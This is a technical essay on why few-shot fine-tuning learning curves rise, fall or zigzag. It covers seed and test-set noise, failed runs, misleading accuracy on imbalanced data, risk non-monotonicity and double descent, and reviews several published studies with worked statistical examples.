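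They trained on RTE or on a two-class version of MNLI, then tested on the same dataset and on the word-overlap part of HANS, where always giving the same answer scores 50%. With 16 RTE examples in the prompt, the largest model averaged 61.7% on RTE and 60.5% on HANS. With MNLI examples, it averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 56.7% on HANS. The table shows how many points fine-tuning on 16 examples gained or lost compared with in-context learning.

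| Model size | RTE | HANS, after RTE | MNLI | HANS, after MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | +1 | +12 | −1 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 0 | +11 | −3 | +8 |
| 30 billion | +1 | −2 | −6 | 0 |

On HANS, fine-tuning matched in-context learning or did much better at every model size except the largest, where the two were about equal. Results for both methods varied widely from one set of examples to another. On a third task, QQP, neither worked well, and only 10 of the 70 models fine-tuned on 16 examples beat the majority baseline.

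These scores come from whichever checkpoint did best on the original dataset. When Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues instead picked the checkpoint that did best on HANS, the 30-billion-parameter model gained 8 to 10 points on HANS and lost only 3 or 4 on RTE and MNLI. A single run can therefore follow quite different rules at different points in training. In some runs with 128 examples, accuracy on HANS changed dramatically after about 75 of the 160 steps. Fifty HANS examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones, probably because so many HANS examples are alike.

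More training data helped the larger models on both kinds of test. The smallest models improved on the original task but still did poorly on HANS, which suggests they got better at using the shortcut. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) likewise finds that larger models rely less on word overlap and that longer fine-tuning may also help.

### Real differences or a finite test set?

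Jordan's interpretation works well when there is plenty of training data, training is stable and the test examples resemble the training examples. Few-shot fine-tuning seldom meets all three conditions. Jordan's image experiments show that the length of training matters too. When training lasted four epochs instead of 64, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points across runs, and it would still have been about 0.52 points on an unlimited test set.

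The SciTail runs of Mosbach and colleagues allow a rough check of the effect of training set size. The development set has 1,304 examples, and Jordan's approximation, which tends to overstate the luck in fine-tuned models, gives these figures:

| Training examples | Observed standard deviation | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| 23,600 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 1,000, with longer training | 0.9 | 0.69 |

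Luck could explain all of the spread with the full dataset, but probably not all of it with 1,000 examples. It also explains part of the gap between the two rows, because a less accurate model has more borderline examples that it can get right or wrong by chance.

For few-shot fine-tuning, the better reading is that successful runs really differ and that a small test set adds noise. The differences are clearest on unfamiliar data. On a test set that resembles the training data, a gap of a point or two between two runs may be only luck. None of these studies applied Jordan's split-half test to models trained on tens of examples, though it is easy to do. If the seeds that do best on one half of the test set also do best on the other half, the differences are real.

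## How chance and the choice of metric bend a shot-count curve

A shot-count curve can fall between two sizes even though expected performance rises, because each point averages only a few noisy scores. Failed runs make this worse because they can lower the average while the successful runs improve. Accuracy can also mislead on imbalanced data, where a model that has learned nothing can score high and may score lower when it starts to learn.

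### The chance that a gain looks like a loss

Suppose that going from 100 to 200 examples raises expected performance by δ points, and that someone makes m independent runs at each size. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ, an average of m scores has a variance of σ²/m. The variances of the two averages add up, so the difference between them has a variance of 2σ²/m. Its mean is δ and its standard deviation is σ√(2/m). If the difference roughly follows a normal distribution, the larger training set looks worse with probability

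Φ(−δ / (σ√(2/m))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a real gain of two points, the formula gives these chances of seeing a loss:

| Standard deviation of single scores | 1 run per size | 3 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 0.7% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 2.5 points | 29% | 16% | 4% | below 0.1% |
| 5 points | 39% | 31% | 19% | 0.2% |
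| 10 points | 44% | 40% | 33% | 8% |

Zhang and colleagues' corrected BERT-large runs had a spread of 2.5 points on the full RTE training set, and up to 4.2 points with 1,000 examples and three epochs. With a spread that large, three runs per training-set size are not much better than one for detecting a two-point gain.

The spread often shrinks as the training set grows. If it is σ₁ at one size and σ₂ at the other, σ√(2/m) becomes √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/m).

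### Curves with more than two sizes

Neighbouring steps of a longer curve share a score. If that score happens to be too high, the gain at the first step looks too large and the gain at the second too small. With equal spreads, neighbouring differences have a correlation of −1/2, which makes two falls in a row less likely than if the steps were independent. With δ = 2 at every step, σ = 5 and one run per size, the probability of two falls in a row is about 8%, compared with 0.39 × 0.39, or 15%, for independent steps.

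This makes zigzags common. In the same example, a curve with three sizes goes up once and down once 62% of the time, even though expected performance rises at both steps. If the two steps were independent, this would happen only 48% of the time.

If extra examples make no difference, each of three consecutive scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the middle one is a peak a third of the time. A flat curve measured at eight training-set sizes therefore has two peaks on average between its end points, and the chance that it rises at every step is 1 in 40,320.

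The expected number of falls is the sum of the chances of a fall at each step. Six sizes make five steps, so with a 39% chance at each, a method that steadily improves will show about two falls on average.

### Nested samples and a shared test set

With nested samples, an unlucky choice of examples at one size carries over to the next. Scores at the two sizes tend to be too low or too high together, so part of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference between the averages is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/m. With ten runs, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance of a false loss from 19% to 10%.

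That benefit requires a new chain of nested samples for every repeat. Often all the runs use the same chain and only the seed changes, in which case more runs do nothing to average out the choice of examples. Let τ be the standard deviation due to the examples and ω the standard deviation due to everything else, so that σ² = τ² + ω². With one chain, the variance of the difference is

2τ²(1 − ρ) + 2ω²/m,

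where ρ now refers only to the effect of the examples. Take τ = 3 and ω = 4, which keeps σ at 5, and ρ = 0.5. Even 100 seeds per size leave a 26% chance of a false loss, compared with 0.2% when every run draws new examples. A drop of this kind comes back with every new set of seeds, so it looks real, but it may disappear when someone labels a different batch of texts.

The test set also adds noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. At 80% accuracy on 200 items, the formula used for a development set gives a standard error of 2.8 points. If each training-set size were tested on different items, the difference between the scores at two sizes would have a standard error of 4.0 points.

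Normally both sizes use the same items, and models tend to find the same items hard. Miller's formula for the difference subtracts twice the covariance of the two models' item scores:

variance of the difference = (Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B)) / N.

With a correlation of 0.5 between the item scores, the standard error falls from 4.0 points back to 2.8. The standard error can be much larger if items come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that it was three times what the simple formula gives.

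Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this noise into two parts. Prediction noise comes from different answers to the same item, for instance because the training seed changed, and averaging over runs reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of test items, so it remains however many runs are averaged. Wang points out that a training curve, which plots a model's score during training, shows only the prediction noise, because every point uses the same items. The same is true of a shot-count curve with a fixed test set.

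Suppose that extra examples change the chance of a correct answer by different amounts on different items, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On a test of 200 items, this variation adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2/√200, or 1.4 points, to the measured difference. With δ = 2, σ = 5 and 100 runs per size, the chance of a false loss rises from 0.2% to 10%. Here δ is the gain over all items that could have been in the test.

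In most of Wang's comparisons between language models, the data noise was smaller than the prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the data noise for two training curves that started from the same checkpoint was about a sixth of the prediction noise. Those models write long answers, which vary more than a classifier's labels, so the ratio may differ in few-shot fine-tuning. But with only a few runs per training-set size, run-to-run variance is usually the bigger problem, and the test set limits precision only once there are many runs.

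For two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

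### When the average includes failed runs

So far, σ has stood for an ordinary spread around a typical score. When some runs fail, the scores form two groups. Let q be the share of runs that fail, f the average score of failed runs and s the average score of successful ones. Then

mean = (1 − q)s + qf

variance = (1 − q)σₛ² + qσ_f² + q(1 − q)(s − f)²,

where σₛ and σ_f are the standard deviations within the two groups. The last term, which comes from the gap between the groups, is usually much larger than the others.

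In the following invented example, successful runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, and failed runs all score 53, about the majority baseline on RTE.

| | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| Average of successful runs | 70 | 72 |
| Share of runs that fail | 10% | 30% |
| Average of all runs | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Median of all runs | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| Standard deviation of all runs | 5.4 | 8.9 |

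The overall average falls by two points even though the successful runs improve by two points. A failure rate of just under 20% at the larger size would have cancelled the improvement. The failure rate could rise like this if, for example, bigger batches reduce the number of training steps.

In this example expected performance does fall, so more runs would confirm the drop. The remedy is to fix the training procedure rather than remove examples. Plotting the failure rate and the average of the successful runs separately makes this visible. But the average of the successful runs can't replace the overall average, because anyone who can do only one run still has a 30% chance of getting a useless model.

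Failed runs can also make a larger training set look worse than a smaller one by chance, even when the failure rate stays the same. Suppose each run has a one-in-five chance of failing at either size, and all successful runs score exactly 70 at the smaller size and 72 at the larger one. With five runs per size, each failure lowers the average by three or four points. The larger set then looks worse whenever it has more failed runs than the smaller one, which happens 34% of the time. The normal formula gives 36%, so it's a fair approximation even here.

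### Two groups of runs behind jumps and U-shapes

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this kind of mixture behind sudden jumps in scaling curves. These curves plot scores against model size, usually with only one run per size. They trained small models from scratch to add numbers, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs formed one group with high accuracy and another with low accuracy. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. A curve drawn from single runs could look smooth or show a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

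Some jumps come from the metric alone. Under exact match, a 40-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If errors in different digits are independent, raising the accuracy per digit from 95% to 99% raises the share of correct answers from 13% to 67%. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the loss. The two groups were still there, so exact match had not created them.

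In a second task, counting from one number to another, the average accuracy of four-layer models first fell and then rose as the models got wider. Each size had 250 runs, so bad luck with a few seeds can't explain the dip. Among runs with at least 50% accuracy, the average rose with each increase in width. The U-shape came from changes in the share of runs that succeeded, much like the falling average in the invented example.

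Both tasks vary the size of the model, while a third experiment, closer to fine-tuning, varied the training data. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained it on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero because their answers weren't in the right format. With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or better.

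More task data had changed a run's odds of success, not just improved every run a little. This result is weak evidence about practical few-shot classifiers, since even the better group of runs often scored little above guessing. Runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model did not split into two groups with 10% MMLU questions.

Runs in a low-scoring group may have trained successfully but generalised badly. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, using training questions that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. With some seeds, the models learned the wrong rule and scored near zero on test sentences where the two rules produce different questions. These runs differed in how they generalised, as BERT runs did on HANS.

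### Two peaks in a GPT-3.5 curve

Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions*, reported a curve with two peaks and attributed its shape to forgetting. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to predict the results of experiments meant to reduce food waste or change what people eat. The team extracted 208 effects from 74 papers and wrote a prompt for each, keeping 144 for training, 23 for validation and 41 for testing. They trained models on between 10 and 144 prompts. The models trained on 75 and 130 prompts did best, and those trained on numbers in between did worse.

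They suggest that 75 prompts adjust the weights optimally, that further training erases earlier knowledge, and that the weights reach another optimum at 130. As a further test, they added the 23 validation prompts to the training set, bringing it to 167 prompts. The results were worse again, which they took as confirmation.

Kaiser and colleagues averaged their results over ten repeats, but each repeat only queried the same fine-tuned model again. They do not report repeating the fine-tuning, so each point on the curve appears to come from a single fine-tuning run. The ten repeats therefore measure how much one model's answers vary, not how much the score would change with another seed or another 75 prompts.

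The test set is also very small, with only 41 items, so each item is worth 2.4 points. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 6.2 points. If the item scores of two models have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the models' accuracies also has a standard error of about 6.2 points, so a gap of less than 12 points could easily be due to chance. The true standard error may be larger because many of the effects come from the same papers.

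Chance alone gives a flat curve measured at eight sizes two peaks on average, so finding two is not surprising. The result with 167 prompts is another point with the same weaknesses. OpenAI's service also chose the learning rate and other settings automatically, so they may have differed between sizes.

Forgetting is still a possible cause of the decline, but it doesn't explain why the model would recover at 130 prompts. Kaiser and colleagues also connect the decline to language models' difficulty with long contexts. That seems mistaken, because adding training prompts doesn't make any single prompt longer. To test their forgetting explanation, someone would have to repeat the fine-tuning at 75, 100 and 130 prompts with new samples and check whether the models had lost earlier abilities.

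Another result suggests caution about the second peak. On 12 experiments that were unpublished at the time, the model trained on 130 prompts predicted the direction of the effect correctly 55% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 50%.

### One hundred runs per size

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on eight datasets, starting with one example per class and increasing the number exponentially up to the full dataset. They made 100 runs at every size, each with a new data split, new training examples, new starting weights and a new data order. The average score rose consistently with the number of examples.

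| | Kaiser and colleagues | Pecher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10 to 144 | One per class up to the full dataset |
| Fine-tuning runs per size | Apparently one | 100 |
| What changes between repeats | The model's generated answers | Examples, split, starting weights, data order, dropout |
| Test items | 41 | About 1,000 |
| Standard error from the test items, at 80% accuracy | 6.2 points | 1.3 points per run |
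| Shape of the curve | Peaks at 75 and 130 | Average rises |

The second study shows that few-shot fine-tuning curves don't have to rise and fall. It used different models and tasks from the first, though, so it doesn't prove that the GPT-3.5 curve would become smooth with more runs. Pecher and colleagues also increased the batch size from 4 to 32 as the training set grew, so the amount of data wasn't the only thing that changed.

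They mainly asked how many labelled examples a small fine-tuned model needs to beat a much larger general model with no training on the task. They define two break-even points. The first is where the fine-tuned model's average score overtakes the general model's. The second is where the fine-tuned model's average minus one standard deviation overtakes the general model's average plus one standard deviation. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

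| Dataset | Labels to beat a prompt without examples: first → second point | Labels to beat a prompt with examples: first → second point |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 350 → 900 | 9,000 → 20,000 |
| MRPC | 350 → 500 | 375 → 700 |
| CoLA | 350 → 700 | 500 → never |
| BoolQ | 4,250 → 6,000 | 5,000 → never |
| AG News | 40 → 60 | 300 → 800 |
| TREC | 30 → 50 | 250 → 600 |
| SNIPS | 30 → 40 | 50 → never |
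| DB-Pedia | 40 → 40 | 50 → 100 |

Pecher and colleagues conclude that taking variance into account raises the number of labels a fine-tuned model needs to outperform a prompted general model by an average of 100% to 200%. The increase depends heavily on the type of prompt. In the table, it averages about 60% against a prompt without examples, whose scores hardly vary. Against a prompt with examples, it averages over 120%, even without the three datasets where fine-tuning never outperforms the general model once variance is counted. On SNIPS, 50 labels are enough if variance is ignored, but all 15,000 are too few if it is counted. Much of this effect comes from the general model, because a prompt's score depends strongly on which examples it contains, whereas the spread of the fine-tuned models almost disappears on large training sets.

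The first break-even point compares averages over 100 runs. The standard error of each average is only a tenth of the standard deviation, so the experiment locates this point fairly precisely. The second point estimates how many labels make a single fine-tuned model likely to beat the general model, so it uses the full standard deviation, which doesn't shrink with more runs. If both models' scores are normally distributed, a single fine-tuned model at the second point still scores below a single run of the general model 8% of the time when the two have equal spreads, rising to 16% when only one of them varies.

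### High accuracy from the most frequent answer

Repeated runs don't help if the metric is misleading. Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, trained RoBERTa-large on 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 examples from each of four tasks. One task was to sort news excerpts about nationalist parties by how strongly the party opposed the European Union, with three possible answers. The middle answer, moderate opposition, was correct for 83% of the excerpts.

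On this task, accuracy was already high with the smallest training sets because poorly trained models always gave the middle answer, which was usually correct. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, is only 0.30 for such a model, because it scores 0.91 on the middle class and 0 on the other two.

| European Union task | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle answer | 0.83 | 0.30 |
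| RoBERTa-large, full training set | 0.88 | 0.72 |

A fully trained model scores only five points higher than one that has learned nothing when measured by accuracy, but 42 points higher when measured by macro-F1. Macro-F1 rose quickly on all four tasks and then levelled off, mostly between 200 and 500 examples.

Accuracy can fall while a model is learning. In an invented test set of 200 excerpts, 166 belong to the middle class and 17 to each of the other two. A model that always gives the middle answer gets 166 right, or 83%. With more training examples, the model begins to recognise the rare classes. It finds 10 of the 17 excerpts in each, but it also wrongly assigns 28 of the 166 middle excerpts to them. Its accuracy falls to 79%, with 158 right, while its macro-F1 rises from 0.30 to 0.61. If the full training set then brings accuracy to 88%, the accuracy curve dips and recovers although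 the model was improving throughout.

Macro-F1 is noisy on small test sets because each rare class counts as much as the common one. With 17 excerpts in a class, the share a model finds has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A curve based on macro-F1 avoids the false head start at 50 examples, but the test set needs more items from the rare classes before the curve's smaller bends can be distinguished from chance.

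## When more examples lower expected performance

Some declines remain no matter how many runs are averaged, because expected performance is lower with the larger training set. Quirks of the training procedure, such as a final batch with only one example, can cause this. But expected performance can also fall when training always finds the model that best fits the training data.

### Risk monotonicity

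Learning theory usually measures performance by risk, the expected loss on a new example, so lower is better. Let A(Sₙ) be the model that a learning method A produces from a random training set Sₙ of n examples, and let R be its risk. The method is risk-monotone at size n, for a given source of data, if

E[R(A(Sₙ₊₁))] ≤ E[R(A(Sₙ))].

*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) introduced a version of the earlier definition of a monotone curve that uses losses instead of scores, so the expected risk must never rise when a training example is added. The paper asked whether empirical risk minimisers, which choose the model with the lowest average loss on the training set, meet this definition. It proved that linear models without an intercept fail to meet it under the squared, absolute and hinge losses. For every training set size n, there is some source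 of data for which one more example raises the expected risk.

One of their examples needs only a model with a single weight h, which predicts y = hx. In 10% of examples x = 1 and y = 1, so h = 1 fits perfectly. In the other 90%, x = 0.1 and y = 1, so h = 10 fits perfectly. The loss is the absolute error |hx − y|. With k examples of the rare kind and m of the common kind, training minimises

k|h − 1| + 0.1m|h − 10|.

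This works like a vote in which a common example has a tenth of the weight of a rare one. The result is h = 1 if k is at least m/10, and h = 10 otherwise. On new data, h = 1 has a risk of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and h = 10 has a risk of 0.1 × 9 = 0.90, so h = 1 is slightly better.

A single rare example is enough to win the vote in a training set of 11 examples. In a set of 12, the 11 common examples outvote a single rare one, so the set must contain two rare examples for them to win.

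| Training examples | 1 | 11 | 12 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare examples needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of learning h = 1 | 10% | 69% | 34% | 66% | 41% |
| Expected risk | 0.891 | 0.838 | 0.869 | 0.841 | 0.863 |

The risk jumps again at 34 examples, at 45, and at every eleventh example after that. The jumps get smaller but never stop.

None of the usual explanations applies here. The optimisation is exact, the labels contain no noise, the model has only one weight, and training and testing use the same loss. The example is also consistent with the well-known theorems that link more data to smaller errors, because those theorems only give upper limits on the error. As Loog and colleagues point out, the error can rise while its upper limit falls.

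Some methods are risk-monotone on any data. One is a classifier that memorises its training examples. If an input exactly matches one or more of them, it predicts their most common label, and otherwise it gives a fixed default answer. This classifier is nearly useless on text because inputs seldom repeat.

The example proves that such declines are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common or large. Its distribution is artificial, and the jump in risk at 12 examples is less than 4%.

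### Peaking and dipping

Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, distinguish two common shapes, both named for how the error changes. In peaking, the error rises to a maximum and then falls again, and unlimited data usually gives the best results. A score that rises, falls and rises again fits this pattern. In dipping, the error falls at first, then rises and never returns to its minimum, so some finite training set gives better results than an infinite one.

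Dipping requires two things. The best possible classifier must lie outside the set of models that the method can produce, and the method must minimise something other than the measure used for the test. An invented example has both:

- 60% of examples have x = 0 and a negative label.
- 38% have x = 1 and a positive label.
- 2% are outliers with x = 100 and a negative label.

The method codes the labels as −1 and +1, fits a straight line by least squares, and classifies each point by the sign of the line's value there. A training set without outliers gives a line that separates points at 0 from points at 1, so the classifier gets only the outliers wrong, an error rate of 2%. An outlier in the training set tilts the line too far to separate the other two groups. With plenty of data, the classifier then labels everything negative and gets 38% wrong.

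Small training sets do better because they usually contain no outliers. With 10 examples, 82% of training sets have no outliers, and the expected error rate is about 10%. With 200 examples, only 2% have none, and the expected error rate is about 37%. Adding another 100,000 examples would not help, but using a different loss function might reduce the error.

Fine-tuning always has a mismatch between the training loss and the evaluation metric, since it minimises the logarithmic loss and researchers report accuracy or F1. The other condition, that the model cannot represent the best rule, is less likely to hold, because a network with hundreds of millions of weights can represent almost any rule. Dipping is therefore a less likely cause than peaking in few-shot fine-tuning, though a short training run may not reach the rules the network could represent.

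### The peak in linear regression

Researchers observed peaking long before the term "double descent" became popular in 2019 for curves that plot error against model size. Loog and Viering trace the first observation to 1989, in a linear classifier fitted by least squares. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) explains that the peak depends on the number of examples relative to the complexity of the model, so it can appear when either the model or the training set grows.

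*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) isolates the effect of the training set in a simple case. Each input x has d independent, normally distributed numbers. The label is y = ⟨x, β⟩ plus noise with variance σ², where β holds the d true weights. With fewer than d examples, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, including the noise. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest one, called the minimum-norm solution.

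Its errors come from two sources. First, n examples give information only about the part of β that lies in the n directions they span. The squared norm of the missing part averages (1 − n/d)‖β‖², which shrinks with every example. Second, the weights fit the noise, and this error grows with n until n reaches d.

To fit the noise in one example without disturbing the fit to the others, the weights have to move along the part of that example that is perpendicular to the others. With n examples, that part lies in a space of only d − n + 1 dimensions. When n is close to d, the part is very short, so the weights must move a long way to fit even a little noise. The inverse of its squared length averages 1/(d − n − 1), and summing over the n examples gives a noise error of σ²n/(d − n − 1).

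The excess risk is the risk beyond the unavoidable σ². Nakkiran gives an approximation for large d, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact formulas:

- (1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ²n/(d − n − 1), if n ≤ d − 2
- σ²d/(n − d − 1), if n ≥ d + 2

In between, when n is within one of d, the expected risk is infinite. For d = 100, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formulas give:

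| Examples | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from unseen directions | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error from fitted noise | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 2.50 | ∞ | 2.78 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Excess risk | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 2.60 | ∞ | 2.78 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The excess risk reaches its first minimum at 49 examples and does not fall below that level until 135 examples. From 75 to 125 examples, the fitted model does worse than a model that ignores its input and always predicts zero, which has an excess risk of 1. Repeating the experiment with new training sets would confirm this.

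This peak requires noise. When σ² = 0, only the first source of error remains, and each example up to the hundredth reduces the expected error.

### Why regularisation flattens the peak

Regularisation penalises large weights, which limits how closely the model can fit noise. Ridge regression, the standard version for linear regression, adds λ‖w‖² to the total squared error, where w is the weight vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

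The effect of ridge regression in each direction depends on how well the training inputs cover that direction, which a singular value γ measures. Plain least squares turns noise of size 1 in a direction into a weight error of 1/γ. Ridge regression with penalty λ reduces that error to γ/(γ² + λ). With λ = 25, the error in a well-covered direction with γ = 15 falls only from 0.067 to 0.060, while the error in a barely covered direction with γ = 0.5 falls from 2 to 0.02. Ridge regression also multiplies the true signal by γ²/(γ² + λ). It keeps 90% of the signal in the well-covered direction but only 1% in the other, where the noise would have overwhelmed the signal anyway.

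Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that the best choice of λ removes the peak completely in this setting. The best λ is dσ²/‖β‖², whatever the number of examples, which is 25 in the worked case. The excess risk then becomes the expected value of

Σ σ² / (γᵢ² + λ),

summed over all d directions. Another example can raise the singular values but never lower them, so no term in the sum can grow. In the worked case, a standard approximation for large d gives these values:

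| Examples | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 2.60 | ∞ | 2.78 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 25 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

In this setting, a penalty stronger than the best one also gives a monotone curve, so setting it too high does not bring back the peak. In experiments, tuned regularisation also removed the peak for some more complex models, including convolutional networks.

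The guarantee does not hold for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case with non-normal inputs and uneven noise in which expected test error still rises with more examples, even at the best λ. Loog and colleagues found a case in which a small penalty made a monotone curve non-monotone. Choosing λ also requires either knowing σ² and β or tuning on held-out examples, which are scarce in few-shot work.

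### Does this explain few-shot fine-tuning?

If d is the number of weights, the answer is no. BERT-large has about 340 million weights, so the peak would come at about that many examples. With 1,000 examples, the noise error would be less than a millionth.

But BERT-large scores about 90% on film reviews after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, while the same formula implies that it would learn almost nothing from that many, since they would reveal only three millionths of ‖β‖². The formula assumes that all directions matter equally, but pretraining has evidently made a few of them matter far more than the rest. The position of a peak could therefore depend on a number much smaller than the number of weights, perhaps even in the hundreds, and that number can't be determined from the size of the model.

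The risk is clearer when someone freezes the network and trains only a linear output layer. BERT-large produces 1,024 numbers per text, so the test error of an unregularised least-squares classifier trained on them could well peak at around 1,000 examples.

The closest direct evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Frozen Overparameterization*, Dar, Luzi and Baraniuk (2022) fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and vision transformer models. They trained for 8,000 epochs on sets ranging from fewer than 10 images per class to about 100, often with deliberately wrong labels. Double descent was more likely when the new training set was fairly large and had wrong labels, and less likely in few-shot training. With some small training sets, a network trained from scratch showed double descent while a pretrained one did not. They conclude that pretraining acts as regularisation, and does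 so more strongly when the new training set is small.

This is only indirect evidence against peaking as an explanation. Dar and colleagues tested no language models, and they looked for a peak in the error as training went on, not as the number of examples grew. Both kinds of peak tend to appear when a model is only just able to fit its training data, but one can occur without the other.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent mostly matters only in laboratory experiments. They note that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, and suggest that ordinary precautions such as early stopping prevent it. Those studies mainly concern pretraining, so they too provide little evidence about fine-tuning on 50 labelled examples. Still, none of these studies has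 shown a double-descent peak in few-shot fine-tuning of a language model, and the available evidence makes one unlikely under normal settings.

### How often real curves get worse

Yan and colleagues' database of learning curves provides the best evidence of how common declines are outside constructed examples. On the 72 carefully selected tabular datasets, without rescaling the inputs, 11.1% of the curves were significantly non-monotone. They classified 4.4% of all curves as peaking and 7.1% as dipping. These add up to slightly more than the total because each category has its own statistical test, and the test for dipping is less strict.

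The tests compare many pairs of training-set sizes and correct for the number of comparisons. In the worst case, 5% of curves could still fail by chance, so the overall figure for peaking is not convincing alone. The concentration of peaking in a few methods is more persuasive. The table shows the share of curves that were non-monotone or non-convex, meaning they did not show steadily diminishing returns.

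| Method | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Naive Bayes (Bernoulli version) | 28.3% |
| Small neural network | 27.9% |
| Naive Bayes (Gaussian version) | 24.9% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Decision tree | 1.5% |

Linear discriminant analysis peaked when the number of examples was about equal to the number of input columns, as linear regression theory predicts. The ridge classifier, a close relative, also peaked. The sigmoid support vector machine mostly dipped. Some of the neural network's peaks were artefacts of batch size.

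"Dipping" in this database means only that the error was significantly higher at the largest training set size than at some smaller one. In some of those cases, the error might fall again with more data. Yan and colleagues also used each method's default settings, so they can't tell how many of the declines in performance would remain after tuning.

Logistic regression is the closest of these methods to training a classification head, since it minimises the same loss. Its 5.3% is about what chance could produce. That is mildly reassuring for fine-tuning, though a linear model on tabular data is very different from a language model.

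### A peak at 240 facts

The strongest evidence of a repeatable decline in language models' performance with more examples comes from Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to answer factual questions from memory. The Llama 3 models' accuracy rose from 60 training examples to a peak at 240, and had often fallen by 1,920. Training on all the thousands of available examples gave nearly the worst results.

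Ye and colleagues first checked how well each model already knew each fact, by having it complete sentences such as "X is located in …" many times with different wordings. They sorted the facts into five groups and trained on one group at a time. The test score is the average accuracy over all five groups. For Llama 3 8B, it changed as follows:

| How often the model already completed the training facts correctly | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920, with 20% of weights restored |
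|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| More than 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 |

The decline is large when the training facts are new to the model, and small or absent when the model knows them fairly well. The last row of Ye and colleagues' results doesn't support their claim that 240 examples are best whatever the type of data. Their headline 14-point drop reflects both the number of facts and how well the model knew them, because it compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 facts from the middle group. With unknown facts at both sizes, the average drop was 8.9 points.

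Chance can't explain a drop of that size. Ye and colleagues repeated the experiments with newly sampled training sets, though they give the number of repeats as five in one place and three in another. With 1,920 unknown facts, the reported spread across repeats was only 0.4. Chance could explain the small differences in the last three rows of the table, where the spread was between 0.9 and 1.6.

They argue that fine-tuning on many unfamiliar facts changes the weights needlessly and so damages what the model already knew. As evidence, they measured how far the model's predicted probabilities had moved from their pretrained values. The distance shrank between 60 and 240 examples and then grew again, most of all after training on poorly known facts, and the models that had moved furthest also performed worst. They also took the weights that had changed most and restored their pretrained values.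 Restoring 20% of them raised the score of the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts by almost ten points.

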